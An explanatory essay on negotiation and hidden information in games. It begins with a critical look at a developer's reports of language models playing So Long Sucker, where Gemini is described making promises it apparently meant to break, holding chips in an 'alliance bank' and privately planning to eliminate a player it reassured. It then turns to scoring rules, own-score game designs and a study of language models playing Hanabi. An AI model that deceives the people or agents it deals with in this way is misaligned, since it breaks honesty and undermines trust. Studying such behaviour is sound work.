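In its best-known trick, a form of hostage-taking, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promised to return them once the board was clear, and later announced that the bank had closed. The published rules forbid players to give away chips of their own colour, so unless the software allowed it, the chips in the bank must have been prisoners, meaning chips of other colours that players had captured. The rules did not require Gemini to return them.

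A promise to return chips is a lie if the player already intends to keep them, although the developer writes that Gemini never technically lied. In another example, Gemini wrote privately that it planned to eliminate Yellow, then told Yellow that they could both win, which the rules make impossible.

Neither report gives how many promises models made and broke, or how often a player paid for a rescue. The developer instead counted 107 cases in which private notes contradicted public statements. GPT-OSS wrote no private notes in these games, so this method could not have detected any lies it told. The developer also counted "gaslighting phrases" such as "as promised", but a player who had kept a promise might say that too.

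It would also be a mistake to call every broken alliance a betrayal, because two players who agree to cooperate on one capture can honour that deal and still become enemies on the next move. The designers' introduction, reprinted in Cabinet's *The Games Game Theorists Play*, describes temporary agreements as necessary but says only that breaking one may at some point be advantageous. The second report goes further and describes betrayal as mathematically required to win.

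When four copies of Gemini played each other, they talked about taking turns 377 times and never mentioned the bank. The developer concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak, partly because the copies had even win rates. But four copies of one model should each win about a quarter of games however they behave. The fact that they never mentioned the bank is better evidence that Gemini's behaviour depends on its opponents, though it might have responded to what they said rather than judged how strong they were.

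The second report adds 605 completed games in which one person faced three models. People won 88.4% of them, while an average player would win 25%. Most people who played at least one turn didn't finish. The developer argues that they were not quitting when they were losing, because they had been eliminated in only 0.7% of the abandoned games, but a player can see defeat coming long before elimination. Some who tried the public version also complained that captures failed to register and that chips vanished after illegal moves.

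When the models captured a pile, they targeted another model 86% of the time. Choosing at random among the two other models and the human player would give 67%, so the models weakened each other more than chance would predict, which helped the human.

### Ransom when hands are hidden

A hobby variant, *So Long, Sucker* (2019), adds 36 cards and a "blackmail" rule to the original game. It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled study of a card game with both hidden hands and explicit ransom, so what follows is theoretical.

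If hands are hidden, Chloe can demand a ransom for a card she doesn't have. Ana should ask to see the card before she pays. If Chloe has it, she loses little by showing it, so Ana can treat a refusal as a sign that Chloe is bluffing. Even if Chloe has the card, she has to guess how much Ana needs it, and may lose the sale by asking too much.

Hidden hands also make it easier for Chloe to threaten to keep the card. When everyone can see that it is worth only 1 point to her, Ana knows that Chloe would accept 2 coins. If Chloe's hand is hidden, she can claim to be collecting red herself, which would make the card worth, say, 8 points to her. Ana can either pay the 9 coins, which gains her 1 point, or make one final offer of 2, which gains her 8 if Chloe is bluffing and nothing if she isn't. Ana should pay the 9 only if she thinks there is at least a 7 in 8 chance that Chloe is telling the truth.

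If Chloe really needs the card, she can prove it by showing her other reds. But Ana would then learn that a buyout could create only 2 points of surplus instead of 9, and the other players would learn that Chloe needs the card.

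## How the scoring rule changes the reason to hide

A player in So Long Sucker may prefer destroying a rival's chip to selling it, because only one player survives. If players counted only their own points, the holder would gain nothing by destroying the chip. The scoring rule also affects how safely a player can reveal what it needs.

### One trade under different scoring rules

Suppose a trade would give Ana 5 points and Ben 3. In an own-score game Ben accepts, since he gains 3 points and doesn't care about Ana's 5. If they are the only players and the highest score wins, the trade sets Ben back 2 points against Ana. He refuses unless his lead is so large that 2 points don't matter.

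With Chloe in the game, Ben's answer depends on the scores. Suppose this is the last trade of the game. If Ben has 21 points, Ana 20 and Chloe 19, he wins if he refuses the trade and loses to Ana, 25 to 24, if he accepts. If Ben has 23, Ana 20 and Chloe 25, the trade lets him beat Chloe 26 to 25, but Ana loses either way and has no reason to agree. A trade can turn only one player into the winner, so when both can foresee the final scores, the other has no reason to agree to it.

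Earlier in the game, nobody knows who will win, so two players can both improve their chances at the third's expense. The adjustable score that Grosz and colleagues built for Colored Trails gives a rough way to calculate this. If a trade brings player $i$ a gain of $g_i$ points, it is worth

$$g_i + w \cdot \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

to that player, where $N$ is the number of players. In an own-score game, $w = 0$. If everyone shares one total, $w = N-1$. If the highest score wins and the players are roughly level, $w$ is about −1 for small trades. Giving every player a point changes nobody's chance of winning, so a point for Ben must help him as much as a point for each of his rivals hurts him.

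| Scoring rule | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Worth to Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, two players | 2 | −2 | – |
| Highest score wins, three players | 3.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Own score, three players | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Shared total, three players | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ana and Ben could also divide the 8 points of surplus differently. In an own-score game, any division that gives both of them something makes the trade worthwhile. If the highest score wins and all $N$ players' scores are equal before the trade, Ana and Ben each need more than $1/N$ of the surplus. With three players, Ben must therefore get between 2.67 and 5.33 points. With two players, each would need more than half, which is impossible. Players who don't know each other's values are more likely to miss a narrow range than a wide one, so hidden values should prevent more trades when only the highest score wins.

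### What Ben gains by showing his need

Suppose one of Ana's three spare cards is worth 3 points to Ben, and she has time to propose only one swap. If she guesses at random which card he wants, he gains 1 point on average. In an own-score game, he should name the card if he expects her to offer a swap that gains him more than that.

In a two-player game won by the highest score, no division suits both players, so Ben can't get a deal by naming the card he needs. Naming it can also hurt him. Suppose the three cards lie on the table, and next turn Ben will take the one he needs and score 3 points. Ana can first spend 2 points to remove one card. If she knows which card he needs, she gains a point on him by removing it. If she has to guess, she would spend 2 points to lower his score by only 1 on average, so she leaves the cards alone and Ben gets his 3 points.

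In a game where only her own score mattered, Ana would not give up 2 points just to stop Ben. *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive* uses a similar example to distinguish the two kinds of game. A player who needs the highest score would give up ten points to make every rival lose twenty, but a player who counts only its own points would keep the ten.

A third player changes who has a reason to interfere. Ana would no longer give up 2 points to make Ben lose 3, because Chloe would benefit from Ben's loss without giving up any points herself. But Chloe now has a reason to stop Ana and Ben from trading with each other. Their trade hurts her as much as losing 4 points would, so she would give up almost that much to prevent it. Ben should therefore tell Ana privately what he needs. In an own-score game, he can ask everyone and may find a better partner that way.

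The own-score rule removes the motive for spite, but a greedy player can still exploit what it learns. If Ana can take the card Ben needs for 2 points and sell it to him for almost 3, she profits under the own-score rule too. She has to know which card he needs, so Ben still has some reason not to tell her.

### Games built around own scores

*Cohabitive Game Design*, a collection of posts about own-score games, says the first deliberate examples appeared around 2022. It argues that designers should make their games at least partly own-score if they want players to trade as people do in real life.

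Screwtape's definition excludes generosity as well as spite. Suppose Ben could give up 1 point to bring Ana 10. He would do it if they shared a total, but if he counts only his own points, he refuses unless Ana gives him something worth more than a point in return. They therefore have to negotiate an outcome that a team would choose automatically.

Mako Yass's main example is Optimal Weave, originally called Peacewager 1. Each player controls two characters on a shared landscape of tiles. On a turn, a character can move one space and use its special abilities, which change the land or affect other characters. One ability turns a forest into a field, and another freezes a lake.

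Players' scores depend on the landscape when the game ends. Each player has a few value cards, such as one that gives a point for every remaining forest. Some cards reward combinations, such as volcanoes next to lakes, and most characters lose points for holes in the ground. All the value cards are face up, so everyone knows what the others want.

Players can still reach a bad outcome when they know exactly what each other values. Suppose Ana scores points for forests and Ben for fields, and each can convert the other's tiles. Whoever stops first loses tiles to the other. If much land is at stake, they may keep converting tiles until the game ends and never repair the holes that lose them both points, because neither can rely on the other to keep a truce.

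Yass's solution was to let players sign any contract they liked. A player who breaks one loses their pieces and their whole score. Ana and Ben can therefore divide the land, sign a contract to leave each other's half alone, and spend their remaining turns on repairs.

Yass reports that players in the early test games spent most of their time explaining the game to each other. They wanted others to understand what they needed, what they could offer in return, and which pieces of land they would defend. Yass thinks they gained when others knew more about them. That fits the calculation for Ben in an own-score game, but the evidence comes from informal play, and nobody compared these games with ones in which players hid their value cards. Yass also acknowledges that the players may have talked so much because the game was new and they were keen to learn it.

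### Contracts that enforce threats

Enforceable contracts can also make open values dangerous. Yass gives the example of a player who signs a contract to kill another player's piece unless the victim burns their own mountains. No playtester tried this, and Yass doesn't know what would have happened if someone had.

Without a contract, the victim might doubt a threat to kill a piece, because killing it removes a possible trading partner. But a killer who has signed a contract would lose their whole score by backing down. An extortionist can also use the value cards to see which pieces of land the victim most wants to protect.

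A victim could defend himself by signing first. If Ben had already signed a contract never to burn a mountain under threat, Ana would gain nothing by threatening him. The result would depend on who signed first and on who has to agree to a contract. If a contract binds only the players who sign it and nobody can sign alone, Ben can refuse to join Ana's, but she could sign one with Chloe that obliges her to attack him.

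The published rules leave such questions open. A reader commenting on *Release*, Yass's 2024 post releasing the game as a prototype, complained that the rules didn't say when players could make contracts or what they could agree to. They asked, for instance, whether players could transfer points or cancel an earlier deal. Yass replied that the document was for developers and left some details for them to work out.

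Many players preferred not to use contracts, which puzzled Yass. *Release* describes another measure that might help them, a deck of event cards that slightly varies when the game ends. A player who isn't sure which round is the last has more reason to keep a promise. But if players know the latest round in which the game can end, they can still expect each other to cheat in that round and reason backwards from it.

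### Hidden hands in Chaos Investments

In Chaos Investments, a trading game that Screwtape published in 2025, three to eight players try to beat their own previous records over ten turns. Each player has a face-up card showing which colours of chip score for them. The chips are also in view, but each player holds a hidden hand of *devices*, which are cards that produce chips.

On each turn, a player can trade chips and devices with one neighbour, then use one device, and then exchange chips for points. Players may show a trading partner any part of their hand. They may also make promises about later turns, but these promises are not binding.

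Each player trades with the neighbour on one side in odd turns and the neighbour on the other side in even turns. If Ana lends Ben a device on turn 7, he can return it on turn 9. If she lends it to him on turn 9, the game ends before they can trade again, so she should treat it as a sale.

The owner of a device that makes black chips might want to reveal it to one player and hide it from the rest. In one of Screwtape's examples, a player who favours black, called an Oil Seeker, uses it to make two chips worth 2 points each. This also creates a unit of pollution, which takes a point from every other player at the end. The Oil Seeker gains 4 points, while the others lose a total of 3 in a four-player game but would lose 5 in a six-player game, more than the Oil Seeker gains.

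Suppose Ana owns the device and Ben is the Oil Seeker. Each time he uses it, he gains up to 4 points and she loses 1, so she can profit by selling it to him at a high price. The other players want to prevent the sale, so Ana gains by showing Ben the device while hiding it from them. The rules don't mention ransom, but nothing stops her from demanding most of what the device would earn him. Under a most-points-wins rule, Ben would value the pollution itself, because every rival loses a point.

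Secrecy may not last long in this game. Screwtape attended about half a dozen games of the current version and found that players could work out most of what was left to do by the fourth or fifth turn, and earlier if people were open about their cards. Players' feedback was mostly positive, with about one frustrated person per game. Nobody measured whether players who showed their hands scored more.

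Screwtape had also designed smaller games to test particular ideas. Six appeared together in January 2025, including Jellychip, which allows players to keep secrets. A reader commented that players will instinctively try to use their secrecy, and that the only real difficulty is deciding to give it up. As with the larger games, this is an argument about the design that no experiment has tested.

### Doubts about own-score games

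Some own-score games already exist. Screwtape counts many online role-playing games, in which a player can want rare loot without minding that others find some too. Pinball players and runners try to beat their personal records. Yass argues that board games designed for this kind of negotiation do not yet exist, though some existing games might work if players ignored the rule that the highest score wins. Researchers had an own-score game much earlier, in 2004, whenever Grosz and colleagues set $w$ to zero in Colored Trails.

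An own-score game can also be violent. One reader of Yass's work proposed a version of the war game Risk in which players score one point for each army they have after ten rounds. Players wouldn't need to finish ahead of each other, but attacking might still be the best way to keep more armies.

A more practical problem, which Yass found in Optimal Weave, is that players can't easily tell whether they have done well. Some characters had harder goals than others, and conditions varied so much that a mediocre score in one game might be impossible in another. Players couldn't reliably judge their progress even against their own earlier scores. Screwtape has a similar worry about adding more luck to Chaos Investments.

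Players may also ignore the scoring rule. Yass found that many people who saw a score assumed they had to get the highest one, whatever the instructions said. In an experiment, if Ben refuses the trade that would give him 3 points and Ana 5, he may be a poor negotiator or may be trying to beat her.

One remedy is to let each player win or lose independently of the others. In Yass's second game, Final Autumn Together, players gather supplies for a sea voyage. At the end, a roll of a twenty-sided die sets the length of the voyage, and everyone with enough supplies wins. Once a player has enough for the fixed part of the voyage, each extra day's supplies raise its chance of winning by five percentage points, until it has enough for the longest possible voyage. A trade that brought Ana five days' supplies and Ben three would raise her chance by 25 points and his by 15, so both have a reason to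 accept. They also know at the end whether they have won.

Games with more than two outcomes need more careful scoring. In another game that Screwtape designed, players most want to escape an island, would next prefer to survive on it, and least want to die. A reader pointed out that players can't decide which risks to take without knowing how much better one outcome is than another. If escape is worth 10 points, survival 9 and death 0, a player should not attempt an escape that carries a 50% risk of death. If survival is worth only 1, it should. When the rules leave these values to the players, everyone knows the order of the others' preferences but not exactly how strong they are.

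Some games also keep each player's goal secret. Yass gives the board game Nemesis as an example and thinks secret goals make negotiation unlikely. Secret goals could also upset the deals that players do make. Suppose Ben promises to protect a forest in exchange for 2 points because he thinks it is worth 3 to Ana, then discovers that it is worth 10 to her. He will feel cheated if the deal binds him, and he may demand more if it doesn't. Players who expect this may wait until all the goals are known, but by then they may have missed the best trades.

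### Hanabi: hidden cards and a shared score

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, all players share one score, so nobody gains by hiding anything. The secrecy has to come from the rules, which make players hold their cards facing outwards so each sees every hand but their own.

The team tries to build five piles, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A complete set of piles scores 25. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give another player a clue. A clue identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in that player's hand, and it must be true. Each clue uses one of a limited supply of tokens, which players can recover by discarding. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card out of order.

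Ana may see that Ben has a red 1 ready to play, but she can't tell him to play it. She can tell him which of his cards are red or which are 1s, and he has to work out why she chose that clue. If the players could talk freely, hidden cards would hardly hinder them.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Hanabi. Teams of two to five copies of the same model played ten games for each team size. One version of the instructions gave the models little more than the current state of the game. Another added strategic advice, a list of what each hidden card could still be, and a request to calculate probabilities.

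| Players | Typical score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best language models | 15–18 |
| Experienced people | 18–23 |
| R3D2, a trained program, with two to four players | at least 20 |
| R3D2 with five players | about 18 |
| Programs that search ahead, playing with copies of themselves | more than 23 |

The scores in the last three rows come from earlier research. The search programs can't see their own cards either, yet they lose fewer than 2 of the 25 points, while the best language models lose 7 to 10. Since the search programs overcome the hidden cards almost completely, most of the language models' losses come from how they play and how they give and interpret clues. The gap may be larger than it looks, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team that ran out of lives keep its points, whereas such a team loses under the published rules of Hanabi.

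Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, while the others scored below 10. The richer instructions raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by an average of 2.7 points, but lowered the scores of nearly all the models without extended reasoning, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost 4.1 points on average. Giving a team more information can therefore lower its score if its members can't use that information.

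A smaller test supports this. Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of several sets of instructions. It averaged 14.5 points with instructions from an earlier study, which listed the possible identities of each card, and 15.4 when the researchers removed that list. It averaged 16.1 when they restored the list and asked the model to calculate probabilities from it. These differences are small and come from a single deal, but they suggest that the model made little use of the list until it was asked to calculate probabilities.

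In a third version, the models had to keep their own notes on what each player knew. The best models could keep track of the game this way, but not reliably. Training on records and move ratings from other models' games raised a small Qwen3 model's score by up to 156%, and it scored 52% higher than GPT-4.1, the best of the models without extended reasoning.

Players who want to cooperate also have to interpret clues in the same way. Programs trained only with copies of themselves can develop private conventions, and they often do much worse with unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues found that language models were less affected by a change of partner. When different models played on the same team, the team's score was between the scores that the weaker and stronger models achieved with copies of themselves.
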